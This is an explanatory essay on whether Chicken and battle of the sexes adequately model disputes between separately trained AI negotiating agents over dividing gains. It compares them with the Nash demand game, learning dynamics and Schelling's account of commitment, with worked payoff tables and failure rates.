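# Do Chicken and Battle of the Sexes Model Conflict Between AI Systems Over Dividing Gains?

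## The two games and the conflict they are meant to represent

Chicken and battle of the sexes are games from game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. Each game has two players with two moves apiece, so there are four possible outcomes. Researchers who study conflict between AI systems often use one of these games to represent a dispute over how to divide a gain.

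In the simplest version of the dispute, two companies can earn 10 together from a joint project. Each has trained an AI agent without consulting the other, and each sends its agent to negotiate. One available contract gives 6 to the first company and 4 to the second, and the only other contract reverses those amounts. If the agents fail to agree, neither company earns anything. *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2021) describes a similar situation, in which companies train negotiating systems separately and then let them meet.

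The *disagreement outcome* is what each party gets without an agreement, here 0 and 0. The *surplus* is how much more the parties can get in total by agreeing, here 10. If the first company had another partner who would pay it 3, the disagreement outcome would be 3 and 0, and the surplus would be only 7. An outcome is *Pareto-optimal* if no other available outcome makes one party better off without making the other worse off. Both contracts are Pareto-optimal, but failing to sign either is not. The Pareto-optimal outcomes together form the *Pareto frontier*.

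*Bargaining failure* means ending at an outcome that is worse for both sides than some agreement open to them. *Distributional conflict* is a dispute over how to share a gain that both sides lose, wholly or partly, if they fail to agree. The political scientist Stephen Krasner used the term for the politics of broadcasting, radio spectrum and satellites, where he found that states mostly disagreed about which point on the frontier to choose. Such a dispute can lead to bargaining failure, but it can also end in a deal. If the companies sign the first contract and the second company resents it, there has been a conflict but no bargaining failure.

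### The two tables

Chicken takes its name from two drivers who steer towards each other. Each wants the other to swerve, and if neither does, they crash. In the negotiation, standing firm means insisting on 6, and yielding means letting the other side have it. If both yield, they split the gain evenly. The first number in each cell is the first agent's payoff.

| Chicken | Agent 2 stands firm | Agent 2 yields |
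|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 stands firm | 0, 0 | 6, 4 |
| Agent 1 yields | 4, 6 | 5, 5 |

Four letters denote the payoffs in any game of this form. T is the payoff for standing firm against a player who yields (6), R is what each player gets when both yield (5), S is the payoff for yielding to a firm player (4), and P is what each gets in the crash (0). The game is Chicken whenever T > R > S > P. That ordering doesn't determine how much worse the crash is than the other outcomes. Clifton (2020), in *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence*, gives a version with payoffs of 1, 0, −1 and −10, in which the other outcomes differ only slightly and the crash is far worse. In the table above, the crash is only a missed deal.

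R. Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa introduced battle of the sexes in 1957, with a story about a couple who want to spend the evening together but prefer different events. In machine-learning papers, the events are two concerts and the game is called Bach or Stravinsky. In the negotiation, each agent names a contract, and the deal goes through only if both name the same one.

| Battle of the sexes | Agent 2 names 6:4 | Agent 2 names 4:6 |
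|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 names 6:4 | 6, 4 | 0, 0 |
| Agent 1 names 4:6 | 0, 0 | 4, 6 |

In battle of the sexes, an agent can be said to stand firm when it names the contract that favours its own company, and to yield when it names the other. Three of the four outcomes are then the same as in Chicken, since two firm agents get nothing and a firm agent gets 6 from one that yields. The games differ only when both agents yield. In Chicken they split the gains evenly, while in battle of the sexes they name different contracts and get nothing. That result is rather odd for a negotiation over money, since people who each offer the other the larger share usually reach a deal. It is natural for a choice between technical standards, because if each company adopts the other's standard, their products are still incompatible.

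The Prisoner's Dilemma, the best-known game about cooperation, represents a different problem. In Clifton's table each player gets −1 if both cooperate and −2 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 0 and leaves the cooperator with −3. Each player does better by 1 by defecting, whatever the other does. So both defect, and both end up worse off than if they had cooperated. But the players agree on what cooperation would be. Stastny and colleagues write that games like this have "a single salient notion" of it, and the difficulty is getting each player to stick to it.

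In battle of the sexes, by contrast, the only difficulty is choosing a contract. Once both agents name the same one, neither gains by switching, so the agreement needs no enforcement. Chicken has both problems, choosing an agreement and enforcing it. As in battle of the sexes, each agent prefers a different one of the two unequal outcomes, but each is also tempted to defect from the even split, because standing firm while the other yields gives a payoff of 6 instead of 5.

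### What an equilibrium settles, and what it leaves open

A *Nash equilibrium* is a pair of strategies in which neither player can do better by changing only its own. It is *pure* if each player simply picks a move. Both games have two pure equilibria, the 6:4 and 4:6 outcomes. In Chicken, the even split is not one of them, for the reason just given.

Each game also has a *mixed* equilibrium, in which the players choose at random and independently. Each player stands firm just often enough that the other does equally well with either move, since otherwise the other would drop the worse one. The mixed equilibrium treats the two sides alike, unlike the pure equilibria, but it wastes some of the gain. With the payoffs above, the players end up with nothing in 4% of plays of Chicken and 52% of plays of battle of the sexes.

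A *correlated* equilibrium does better by giving the players a shared signal. For example, both agents could see the same fair coin toss and choose the 6:4 split on heads and the 4:6 split on tails. Neither gains by ignoring the coin if it expects the other to follow it. They always agree, and each gets 5 on average. In Chicken, the even split gives the same average, but the coin toss has the advantage that neither agent has a reason to depart from it. More elaborate signals are possible, in which each player sees only its own instruction. Stastny and colleagues call the coin toss the most reasonable way to settle Battle of the Sexes when the payoffs are symmetric, since it gives the highest total payoff and the same expected payoff to each player.

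To settle the conflict by tossing a coin, the agents need a coin that both can see, and each has to expect the other to obey it. Two systems from companies that never spoke to each other may have neither the coin nor that expectation. Even with a shared coin, there are still equilibria in which both agents ignore it. More generally, an equilibrium is a combination of strategies that would be stable if the players reached it, but the definition does not cover how they would reach it. If agent 1 plays its part in the equilibrium that favours company 1 and agent 2 plays its part in the one that favours company 2, both stand firm and both get nothing.

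### Social dilemmas and bargaining failure

AI researchers did not always distinguish these problems. Clifton's January 2020 agenda set out a research programme for the Center on Long-Term Risk, which works on reducing the risk of vast suffering from advanced AI. The agenda begins with the *social dilemma*, a game in which everyone is better off if everyone cooperates, but individual rationality may lead players to defect. Clifton classes both the Prisoner's Dilemma and Chicken as social dilemmas, and describes many of the failures he is interested in as mutual defection in a social dilemma.

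His formal definition has four conditions. Mutual cooperation must be better than mutual defection (R > P), better than cooperating alone (R > S), and better than an equal chance of cooperating alone or defecting alone (2R > T + S). There must also be either "greed" (T > R) or "fear" (P > S). The table applies these conditions to Clifton's Prisoner's Dilemma and the two games above, with battle of the sexes relabelled in terms of standing firm and yielding.

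| Condition | Prisoner's Dilemma | Chicken | Battle of the sexes |
|---|---|---|---|
| R > P | yes (−1 > −2) | yes (5 > 0) | no (0 = 0) |
| R > S | yes (−1 > −3) | yes (5 > 4) | no (0 < 4) |
| 2R > T + S | yes (−2 > −3) | no (10 = 10) | no (0 < 10) |
| Greed, T − R | 1 | 1 | 6 |
| Fear, P − S | 1 | −4 | −4 |

Battle of the sexes is clearly not a social dilemma. Chicken narrowly fails the third condition, as does the Chicken table in Clifton's agenda, where both sides of the inequality are 0. Raising R slightly would break the tie, but any dispute purely about division produces the same tie. When two parties divide a fixed gain of 10, every full division adds up to 10, so an even split can never beat taking turns at the larger share. The definition covers only games in which cooperation produces more than taking turns does, so these disputes always fall just outside it.

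By March 2021, the Center on Long-Term Risk was itself distinguishing between two kinds of social dilemma in an overview of its research. The dilemmas that machine-learning researchers had studied have one compelling cooperative outcome, while real problems have several that the parties rank differently. A learning method that led separately trained agents to cooperate in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma often left such agents with needless losses in repeated Battle of the Sexes. The overview also lists five possible causes of conflict between intelligent agents. The crash in Chicken illustrates one of them, incompatible commitments. The other four are uncertainty about the other side's resolve or strength, inability to commit to a deal, misread actions, and a lack of any wish to find an agreement.

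Stastny and colleagues define a *bargaining problem* as a game with several Pareto-optimal equilibria over which the parties have conflicting preferences. Chicken and Battle of the Sexes are both bargaining problems. If the parties do not care which of these equilibria they reach, the game is *pure coordination*, such as choosing which side of the road to drive on.

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) draws the most systematic distinction between miscoordination, where agents with the same goal fail to cooperate, and conflict, where agents with different but overlapping goals end up off the Pareto frontier. To illustrate miscoordination, Hammond, Chan and colleagues ran a small experiment in which they trained one language model on American driving conventions, under which cars pull to the right for an ambulance, and another on Indian ones, under which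 cars pull to the left. The pair failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for models without the special training. Neither side of the road is better in itself for anyone in the experiment, so there is no dispute over how to divide gains.

Hammond and colleagues use "conflict" to cover social dilemmas as well as bargaining failure. One of their examples is a test in which 15 language models managed shared resources such as a fishery. The agents needed to show restraint, but even the most advanced models kept the resource alive in only 54% of cases. Hammond and colleagues describe the other source of conflict as equilibrium selection: a resource may have several reasonable divisions, and parties who make inconsistent demands on it may end up fighting. Over-fishing calls for incentives, monitoring and punishment, whereas inconsistent demands call for a principle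 for choosing among divisions. Stronger punishment may only make each side hold to its demand more stubbornly.

In political science, Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, pointed out that states must agree on the terms of a treaty before anyone can enforce it. He modelled cooperation as a bargain over the terms followed by a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma in which each side may cheat, and he argued that the two phases interact. Real negotiations between AI agents would presumably contain both phases, but Battle of the Sexes models only the bargaining.

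In *Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict*, Torges argues that agents may fail to agree on how to divide gains even if they are very clever or faithfully serve their owners. He compares this to the Cuban Missile Crisis, in which both governments would have regarded nuclear war as a catastrophe and still came close to it. The analogy is weaker than it looks, since the two governments did settle in the end. His other argument is better. If the agents try to settle their dispute by agreeing on a rule for choosing among divisions, they will disagree about the rule, because any rule favours one side. A rule for choosing rules would have the same problem. Torges grants that reasonable agents might deliberate their way to a shared standard, but he sees no guarantee that training produces such agents. Hammond and colleagues similarly predict that better communication and reasoning should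 tend to cure miscoordination, but that greater capability may make outcomes worse when agents have mixed motives.

### What it means for an agent to learn a game

The discussion so far concerns players who know the payoff table and reason about it, but much of the evidence about AI comes from agents that learn by playing many times. Such an agent has a *policy*, a rule that gives the probability of each move in each situation. For a single play of Chicken, the policy is one number, the probability of standing firm. In a repeated game, it can depend on both players' earlier moves. As the agent plays, a training algorithm makes the moves that earned higher payoffs more likely. The agent doesn't need a concept of equilibrium, or even of another player.

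A *naive learner* treats the other player as a fixed part of its environment. In the Chicken table, suppose the other agent has been yielding nine times out of ten. Standing firm then brings 5.4 on average and yielding brings 4.9, so the naive learner becomes firmer. If the other agent has been yielding only half the time, standing firm brings 3 and yielding brings 4.5, so it learns to yield. But the other player is usually learning too, so the environment changes as the agent adapts to it. Hammond and colleagues give the example of Q-learning, a standard algorithm that reliably finds the best policy under modest conditions when it learns alone, but can cycle when several agents with mixed motives use it on each other.

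An *opponent-aware learner* takes into account how its own behaviour changes what the other agent learns. This gives it a reason to stand firm that a naive learner lacks. Standing firm may lead to several crashes at first, but a naive partner learns from them to yield, and after that the opponent-aware learner gets a payoff of 6 each time. One such algorithm, Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness (LOLA), includes the partner's expected next learning step in its own update. Whether opponent-awareness produces cooperation or bullying depends on the game and on the partner, which may also be trying to shape what the learner learns. Hammond and colleagues reported that, as of February 2025, methods of this kind had worked only for relatively simple agents and environments, and nobody had really applied them to agents built on language models.

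### Five questions for every case

Clifton warned that simple payoff tables do not adequately model many interactions. States on the brink of war, for example, have private information, negotiate over long periods and watch each other. The same is true of much ordinary bargaining. A reader can identify what a given model includes by asking five questions.

1. Is the range of splits open? The two tables allow 6:4 and 4:6, and Chicken adds 5:5, but the parties to a real dispute over 10 could often settle on 5.5 or 4.2. Even a prize that nobody can cut up may be divisible in expectation. Clifton gives an example from the political scientist Robert Powell, which works as follows with a territory worth 10. The first country would win a war with probability 0.6, and war costs each side 1. Fighting is then worth 5 to the first country and 3 to the second. A lottery with the same odds is worth 6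 and 4, so both should prefer the lottery. Another version of the agenda, posted in instalments under the name of the Effective Altruism Foundation, spells out the catch: the countries must be able to commit to honouring the result and to disclose truthfully what they know about the odds.

2. Can either side commit? A *commitment* is a move that removes or penalises one's own later options and that the other side can see. Neither table contains one, because the agents choose at the same time. If one agent could visibly bind itself to 6:4 first, the other would do best to go along, which is why the economist Thomas Schelling's reading of Chicken turns on commitment. The ability to bind oneself also matters for keeping a bargain once the parties have made it. Fearon (1995) gives the inability to do so as one of the reasons why states fight when both would prefer a deal.

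3. Does either side know something the other does not? In the tables every payoff is common knowledge. Fearon's other mechanism is that states have private information about their strength and resolve, together with a motive to misrepresent it. Under such uncertainty, Hammond and colleagues explain, each party weighs a more favourable demand against the risk of a refusal. Sometimes the demands turn out to be incompatible even though neither party has miscalculated.

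4. Does delay cost anything? A table with one simultaneous choice has no room for delay. Agents who can come back tomorrow might treat a failed round as a small loss, and Torges considers this objection to the one-shot models. He replies that a very destructive conflict or an irrevocable commitment may leave nothing to come back to. Repetition can also make agents more stubborn, since giving up one round is worthwhile if it moves the other side to the better contract in later ones.

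5. Are the sides alike? Stastny and colleagues call a two-player game symmetric if for every attainable pair of payoffs (a, b) the pair (b, a) is attainable too. Both tables are symmetric, and this is what makes the fair coin such an obvious solution. When one side gains more from its favourite contract than the other side gains from its own, the contract with the highest total need not be the most equal one, and two agents may each have a respectable reason to insist.

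## The Nash demand game: what is lost when only two splits are allowed

Unlike Chicken and battle of the sexes, Nash's game in *Two-Person Cooperative Games* (1953) allows any split. Each player demands a share without knowing the other's demand. If the demands add up to 10 or less, both players get what they asked for. If they add up to more, both get the disagreement outcome, which is 0 here. Demands of 6 and 4 succeed, but demands of 6 and 5 fail. Demands of 5 and 3 also succeed, though the remaining 2 goes to nobody.

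In Nash's full game, before making a demand, each player chooses a threat that it must carry out if the demands are incompatible, according to *Two-Person Cooperative Games with delta-Rationality* (2025). Carrying out a threat usually hurts the player who made it, so the game needs an umpire to enforce threats and contracts, as the economist Eric van Damme pointed out in a 1994 Nobel seminar on Nash's work. The demands are also final, so an agent that asks for 6 and faces a demand of 5 can't then lower its demand to 5.

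### Every exact division is an equilibrium

Suppose agent 2 demands 4. Agent 1 then gets whatever it asks for up to 6, and nothing if it asks for more, so its best demand is 6. By the same reasoning, agent 2's best reply to a demand of 6 is 4. Demands of 6 and 4 are therefore a Nash equilibrium, and a *strict* one, meaning that either agent would do worse if it alone changed its demand. The same argument works for any other split that gives both agents something, such as 5:5, 9:1 or 9.99:0.01.

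There is also an equilibrium in which both agents demand the full 10 and get nothing. Neither can gain by asking for less, since the other has demanded everything. Apart from this case, the pure equilibria are exactly the divisions that use up the whole gain, so equilibrium doesn't determine how much each agent gets. The demand game has infinitely many pure equilibria, while the two small games have two each.

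### How uncertainty about the limit can select one division

Nash knew this, and proposed to choose among the equilibria by making the limit slightly uncertain. Suppose the demands succeed with probability h, which is 1 when they add up to 10 or less and falls quickly towards 0 as their total rises above 10. If agent 1 demands x and agent 2 demands y, agent 1 expects x times h and agent 2 expects y times h.

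An agent that demands slightly more gets more if the deal goes through, but makes the deal slightly less likely. At agent 1's best demand, these two effects balance, so x equals h divided by the rate at which h is falling. The condition for agent 2 is the same with y in place of x. Both agents face the same h, falling at the same rate, so x and y must be equal. As the uncertainty shrinks, both demands approach 5.

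At 6:4, asking for 0.1 more would raise agent 1's payoff by 1.7% and agent 2's by 2.5%, and either increase would add the same risk. Agent 2 therefore has more reason to ask for more, and it has less to lose if bargaining breaks down. *Back to Bargaining Basics* (Rasmusen, 2020) builds a simpler model on the same idea, in which players choose how tough to be and any extra toughness raises the risk of a breakdown. The only equilibrium is again an even split, unless one player is more risk-averse, in which case that player gets less.

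Critics have questioned whether this is a good reason to expect 5:5. R. Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa accepted Nash's mathematics but wrote that they failed to see why it was relevant. Duman and Trockel (2020) objected more specifically in *Nash Smoothing on the Test Bench*, proving that every division giving both sides something passes a version of Nash's test if the uncertainty can weigh differently on the two players. The even split passes the version in which the uncertainty weighs equally on both, so in their view the answer is symmetric because the assumption is.

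In the running example, their result means that the test selects 6:4 if agent 2 thinks a slightly excessive total is one and a half times as likely to wreck the deal as agent 1 thinks it is. Equal estimates might be a natural starting point for two people looking at the same contract. Two systems trained by separate companies on separate data have less reason to share an estimate, and the one with the lower estimate would get more.

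Whether the equilibrium is unique also depends on the shape of the uncertainty. Duman and Trockel give a smooth example of h for which it is unique. With a modest amount of uncertainty, each agent demands 5.05 and the deal fails about 1% of the time. Suppose instead that the limit is equally likely to lie anywhere between 9.9 and 10.1. The risk of failure then rises steeply from zero once the total passes 9.9, so neither agent wants to push the total past that point. Demands of 5.9 and 4 are an equilibrium, and so are many other pairs.

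Nash had already reached the even split by another route in *The Bargaining Problem* (1950), where he assumed that the parties have equal bargaining skill and know each other's preferences. He proposed that a reasonable solution should waste nothing, treat the two sides alike when their situations are alike, and stay the same if options the parties would not have chosen are removed. The only rule with all three properties selects the agreement with the highest *Nash product*, which is one side's gain over its disagreement outcome multiplied by the other side's. An even split gives 5 × 5 = 25, while a 6:4 split gives 6 × 4 = 24.

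If company 1 has another partner who would pay it 3, the Nash product is highest at a split of 6.5 to 3.5. The answer depends heavily on what happens without a deal, and *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) notes that designers of learning agents usually leave this fallback implicit. The paper also works through a case where one party is indifferent to risk and the other values money at its square root. Nash's rule gives the first party 6.67 out of 10, or two thirds of the gain. The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule, which gives each side the same fraction of the highest utility it could get, gives the first party only 6.18.

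Which rule predicts the split depends on what happens when the two demands are incompatible. Anbarci and Boyd (2011), in *Nash demand game and the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution*, studied a demand game in which incompatible demands don't always end the negotiation. With some probability, one of the two demands is picked at random and put into effect. The most robust equilibrium of that game is the Kalai–Smorodinsky division.

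Van Damme drew attention to Nash's idea that a proposed deal has to "compete with small modifications of itself". A 6:4 contract comes under pressure because 5.9:4.1 is available, and then 5.8:4.2. In a small game where the only contracts are 6:4 and 4:6, there are no small modifications, so this pressure towards the middle disappears.

### Cutting the menu to 4 and 6

Now suppose the agents may demand only 4 or 6. If both demand 6, their demands are incompatible. If one demands 4 and the other 6, they claim exactly the whole gain. If both demand 4, they claim only 8, and the rules must specify what happens to the other 2.

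In *Splitting a Pie*, Connell and Rasmusen call it strange for bargainers to agree and then abandon part of the gain. They prefer to divide everything in proportion to the demands, which gives each agent 5 here and produces exactly the Chicken table, with T = 6, R = 5, S = 4 and P = 0. If the leftover is lost, as in Nash's original rules, each agent gets 4. R then equals S, and the game is only on the borderline of Chicken, because a yielding agent gets 4 whatever the other does. If each agent must name a complete contract, the game is battle of the sexes.

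| | Chicken (leftover shared) | Leftover wasted | Battle of the sexes (full contracts) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both stand firm | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| One stands firm, one yields | 6, 4 | 6, 4 | 6, 4 |
| Both yield | 5, 5 | 4, 4 | 0, 0 |

In each version there is one mixed equilibrium. To find it, let p be the probability that the other agent stands firm. Standing firm always brings 6 with probability 1 − p, or 6(1 − p) on average. The payoff from yielding differs between versions:

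- In Chicken, yielding brings 4p + 5(1 − p). This equals 6(1 − p) when p = 1/5, so both agents stand firm in 1/25 of plays, or 4%.
- If the leftover is wasted, yielding always brings 4. This equals 6(1 − p) when p = 1/3, so the agents fail to agree in 1/9 of plays, or about 11%.
- In battle of the sexes, yielding brings 4p. This equals 6(1 − p) when p = 3/5. The agents fail if both stand firm (36%) or if both yield (16%), which makes 52%.

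Each agent's average payoff is 4.8, 4 and 2.4 in the three versions, respectively. The dispute is the same in all three, including the contracts that the companies want. The failure rate ranges from 4% to 52% because the versions differ in what happens when both agents are accommodating.

Varying the size of the disputed gap makes the difference clearer. The table gives the failure rates when the agents contest other pairs of contracts, with the larger share listed first.

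| Contracts in dispute | Chicken | Leftover wasted | Battle of the sexes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.1:4.9 or the reverse | 0.04% | 0.15% | 50% |
| 6:4 or the reverse | 4% | 11% | 52% |
| 7:3 or the reverse | 16% | 33% | 58% |
| 9:1 or the reverse | 64% | 79% | 82% |

As the contracts become more alike, conflict fades away in the first two versions but hardly declines in battle of the sexes. Two agents with almost nothing to fight about still fail to coordinate half the time, because each guesses independently which of two labels to name. So most of the 52% in the 6:4 case is miscoordination and has little to do with the division of gains.

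The mixed equilibrium is also an odd model of bargaining strength. If company 1 could get 3 elsewhere, as in the earlier case, the crash payoffs in Chicken become 3 and 0. Nash's rule then raises company 1's share from 5 to 6.5. But in the mixed equilibrium, agent 2 must now stand firm half the time, because agent 1 is indifferent between its two moves only at that rate. Agent 1's average payoff falls from 4.8 to 4.5. A better alternative would therefore leave company 1 worse off, which is the opposite of what happens in most negotiations.

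Whether agents would ever play these equilibria depends on how they interact. *Learnable Mixed Nash Equilibria are Collectively Rational* (2025) studies agents that each learn without access to the other's payoffs. They do not reliably return to a mixed equilibrium after a small disturbance, and they tend to move away from it if another outcome would be better for both, as is true in all three versions here. In Chicken, for example, if agent 2 stands firm slightly more than 20% of the time, agent 1 does better by yielding. As agent 1 yields more often, standing firm becomes more attractive to agent 2, and the pair ends up at the contract that favours company 2.

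By contrast, in one large population whose members meet at random and can't tell each other apart, firmness becomes rarer when more than 20% of members stand firm, because everyone then does better by yielding. The three rates are therefore more plausible for strangers drawn from one population than for two particular agents that keep adapting to each other.

### Adding a demand of 5

Adding just one more demand changes the status of the even split. Here are the payoffs when the agents may demand 4, 5 or 6 and any leftover is lost.

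| | Agent 2 demands 4 | Agent 2 demands 5 | Agent 2 demands 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 demands 4 | 4, 4 | 4, 5 | 4, 6 |
| Agent 1 demands 5 | 5, 4 | 5, 5 | 0, 0 |
| Agent 1 demands 6 | 6, 4 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

If one agent demands 5, the other gets 5 by asking for 5, 4 by asking for 4, and nothing by asking for 6, so the even split is a strict equilibrium. This is still true if the agents split the leftover evenly, since asking for 4 would then get the agent only 4.5.

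In Chicken, the same 5:5 division is never an equilibrium. The agents reach it by each asking for 4 and sharing the 2 that neither claimed, so either agent could do better by asking for 6 and taking all of the unclaimed 2. In the demand game, two agents can each ask for 5, which leaves nothing unclaimed for either to take. Chicken therefore makes an even split look unstable and dependent on mutual restraint, when in the demand game it is as stable as any other agreement.

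In the demand game, an agent that expects the other to demand 5 does best by demanding 5 itself, so the even split does not need to be enforced by punishing greedy demands. Cheating after the contract is signed is a separate problem.

Demands of 6 and 4 are still an equilibrium in either direction after the new demand is added, and the agents may still disagree about which equilibrium to play. Allowing a full range of demands doesn't guarantee agreement either. Connell and Rasmusen describe mixed equilibria in which the agents choose from a whole interval of demands. If the lowest demand is 4 and the highest is 6, each agent asks for exactly 4 two thirds of the time and for more the rest of the time. The deal then fails in about 7% of plays. Each agent gets 4 on average, the same as with two demands and a wasted leftover, but most of the loss now comes from money that nobody claimed. There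 is one such equilibrium for every lowest demand between 0 and 5, so failure rates can range from almost 0% to almost 100%.

### When two options are all there are

Some disputes have only a few possible outcomes, and the choice between technical standards is the clearest case. If company 1's standard would give the companies 6 and 4 and company 2's would give them 4 and 6, battle of the sexes correctly describes the choice of standard. But it describes the whole negotiation only if neither company can transfer anything to the other. If company 1 could pay company 2 a fee of 1 for adopting its standard, each would end up with 5. A fair lottery between the standards would also give each company 5 on average, if both could commit to it.

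Indivisible goods are a weaker reason to allow only two splits than they seem, because parties often divide several of them at once. In Deal or No Deal, a negotiation game that AI researchers use, two players divide books, hats and basketballs, and neither knows how much the other values each item. One book, two hats and three basketballs already allow 24 divisions, and because the players value the items differently, they have many ways to compensate each other. Li and colleagues (2023) trained agents on this game in *Combining Tree-Search, Generative Models, and Nash Bargaining Concepts in Game-Theoretic Reinforcement Learning*, using the Nash product to choose the mixture of opponents the agents trained against. When the best agents negotiated with people, they achieved total payoffs and Nash products comparable to those of people negotiating with each other.

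Two moves may also be enough when the moves are not demands. A background paper for the 2005 Nobel Prize in economics describes two countries that dispute a territory, where each can mobilise its army or refrain. If both mobilise, war is likely and each expects a payoff of zero. The countries could draw the border anywhere, but the model reflects any bargaining over it only in the payoffs. Chicken is a reasonable model here if the decision to escalate matters more than the exact border. It becomes misleading when readers treat "refrain" as an offer of a particular share.

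A developer might also limit an AI agent to a short menu of options. An agent that can only accept or reject two prepared contracts, with no authority to draft a third or to transfer money, is playing something close to one of the small games. The easiest remedy for bargaining failure is then probably to add a 5:5 split to the menu.

### What adaptive agents demand

H. Peyton Young's *An Evolutionary Model of Bargaining* (1993) describes how agents might arrive at an equilibrium. In its model, members of two populations meet in pairs to play the demand game. Each agent sees only a sample of the other population's demands in recent rounds and makes the demand that would do best against that sample, apart from an occasional random error.

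With demands of 4, 5 and 6, one can work out how many errors it takes to upset each convention. Under a 6:4 convention, an agent on the favoured side drops its demand from 6 to 5 once more than a sixth of its sample shows the other side asking for 5. Under a 5:5 convention, an agent lowers its demand to 4 only once more than a fifth of its sample shows demands of 6. The even split takes more errors to upset, so if errors are rare, the populations spend most of their time there in the long run. The errors play much the same role as Nash's uncertain limit, but here they arise from a specified process.

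Young's model also suggests why the weights might be unequal, as Duman and Trockel allowed. If one population sees larger samples than the other, random errors are less likely to mislead its members, and the lasting custom gives that population more than half. But this result describes only the very long run. When errors are rare, a population that starts at 6:4 may stay there for an extremely long time.

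The philosopher Brian Skyrms used an even simpler process in *Evolution of the Social Contract* (1996). Agents in a single population calculate nothing, and demands that earn more than average become more common. Skyrms found that most starting mixtures lead to everyone asking for half. Others lead to a lasting mixture of greedy and modest agents, in which nobody asks for half.

Both endings are easy to reproduce with demands of 4, 5 and 6 and any leftover wasted. If the three demands start out equally common, asking for 6 does worst and becomes rare. Once fewer than a fifth of agents ask for 6, asking for 5 earns more than asking for 4, and the population moves to the even split. But suppose that two thirds of the population ask for 4 and one third ask for 6. Both demands then earn 4 on average. An agent that asks for 5 succeeds only two thirds of the time and earns 3.33 on average, so demands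 of 5 can't get established. The failure rate is 1/9, the same 11% as before, and it persists even though every agent could ask for 5.

The trap is fairly sensitive to who meets whom. Skyrms argued that equal division becomes more likely when agents tend to meet others like themselves. In the example, the trap disappears if a little over 13% of encounters are set aside for agents of the same kind and the rest are random, because agents that ask for 5 then do well enough with each other to spread. Copies of one AI system meeting each other would be an extreme case, while systems from rival developers would benefit less.

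The agents in both models do little more than react. *Indirect Dynamic Negotiation in the Nash Demand Game* (Guy, Homolová and Gaj, 2022) simulates agents that plan ten rounds ahead and, in some set-ups, learn how the opponent reacts to their demands. The agents bargain over 10 Czech crowns in each of 60 rounds and can demand any whole number from 1 to 9. The table gives averages over a range of settings. The "fixed rule" is a simple pattern modelled on human behaviour, such as asking for more after a round in which money was left over.

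| First agent | Second agent | Rounds with compatible demands | Total earned, out of 600 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plans, does not learn | Follows the fixed rule | 52% | 272 |
| Plans and learns | Follows the fixed rule | 66% | 365 |
| Plans, does not learn | Plans, does not learn | 77% | 438 |
| Plans and learns | Plans and learns | 92% | 535 |

Learning helped, and it did not lead one agent to exploit the other on a large scale. In the last set-up, no agent earned more than 310 crowns, slightly over half of what was available. But each agent's reward combined its own earnings with a penalty for any gap between the sum of the two demands and the full 10. Guy and colleagues varied the weights on these two parts. When two planning agents that did not learn both gave the penalty at least half the weight, every round succeeded. The penalty gives the agents a shared interest in making their demands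 add up to 10, which two agents in a distributional conflict may lack. Both agents also started from a demand of 3, which makes an even split easier to find.

Deep reinforcement learning, in which a neural network represents the policy, has reached equal division in a related game. *Fair collaborative vehicle routing* (2023) studies delivery companies that save money by combining their routes and must divide the savings. Three agents learned by trial and error to propose equal shares and agree in the first round, as theory predicted for that game, and on average their results were within 3.9% of the optimum. One agent makes a proposal and the others respond, so a failed offer is easier to trace than a clash of simultaneous demands. The experiment supports the idea that learners given a continuous range of splits can settle on an equal one, but it is weaker evidence about agents that commit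 to demands without seeing each other's.

An algorithm that computes equilibria as it learns can run into the selection problem. In Nash-Q learning, each agent estimates what every combination of moves is worth, solves the resulting game for a Nash equilibrium, and uses the equilibrium payoff to update its estimates. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), the proof that this method converges requires either that every game along the way has an outcome that is best for all players, or that every game has a saddle point, which here means an equilibrium at which no player is worse off if the others depart from it. Chicken and battle of the sexes meet neither condition. When there are several equilibria, the agents may base their updates on different ones, and their estimates may never settle. In the running example, each agent could value a future negotiation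 at 6, although the two companies have only 10 to share.

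## Brinkmanship and binding commitment: what Schelling's reading adds to Chicken

In Nash's demand game, the agents make their demands at the same time, and neither can do anything beforehand to make its demand more believable. Schelling (1956), in *An Essay on Bargaining*, argued that such preparations often decide who gets the larger share. He was most interested in commitment, which here means visibly giving up the power to yield. Discussions of Chicken often merge commitment with *brinkmanship*, an idea from his later work. Brinkmanship means pressing a demand by raising a shared risk of disaster that neither side fully controls. The two work differently, and the Chicken table includes neither.

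### Giving up the power to yield

Schelling's essay is about the "distributional" side of bargaining. One of his first examples is two dynamite trucks that meet on a road wide enough for one. Each driver would back up if he had to, and each knows this about the other, so reasoning about who will concede is circular. Schelling argued that tactics resolve this, above all a "voluntary but irreversible sacrifice of freedom of choice".

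Schelling illustrated this with a buyer who values a house at $20,000 and wants to pay $16,000. Announcing that he will pay no more is useless, because the seller knows he would. But if he makes an enforceable bet with a third party that forfeits $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000, buying at $17,000 would leave him $2,000 worse off than walking away. The bet turns what would have been a bluff into a true claim, so the seller can only take $16,000 or keep the house.

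An agent that visibly binds itself to 6:4 puts its counterpart in the seller's position, with a choice between 4 and 0. Schelling noted that a bargaining agent can help make such a commitment if its instructions are hard to change and visible to the other side. An AI negotiator might qualify, but only if its company can't quickly change those instructions. The buyer's bet has the same weakness, because the third party can undo it. The seller can offer the third party a modest sum to release the buyer. Without that deal, the buyer would get the house for $16,000 and owe the third party nothing.

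The outcome also depends on when each party commits. Schelling imagined a culture in which the words "cross my heart" make any offer absolutely binding, so whoever says them first wins. But if the parties bargain by letter, and an offer binds its author on signature, both may sign before either letter arrives and be stuck with incompatible demands. A party that can't receive messages has an advantage in this case, because no letter can deter it from signing its own.

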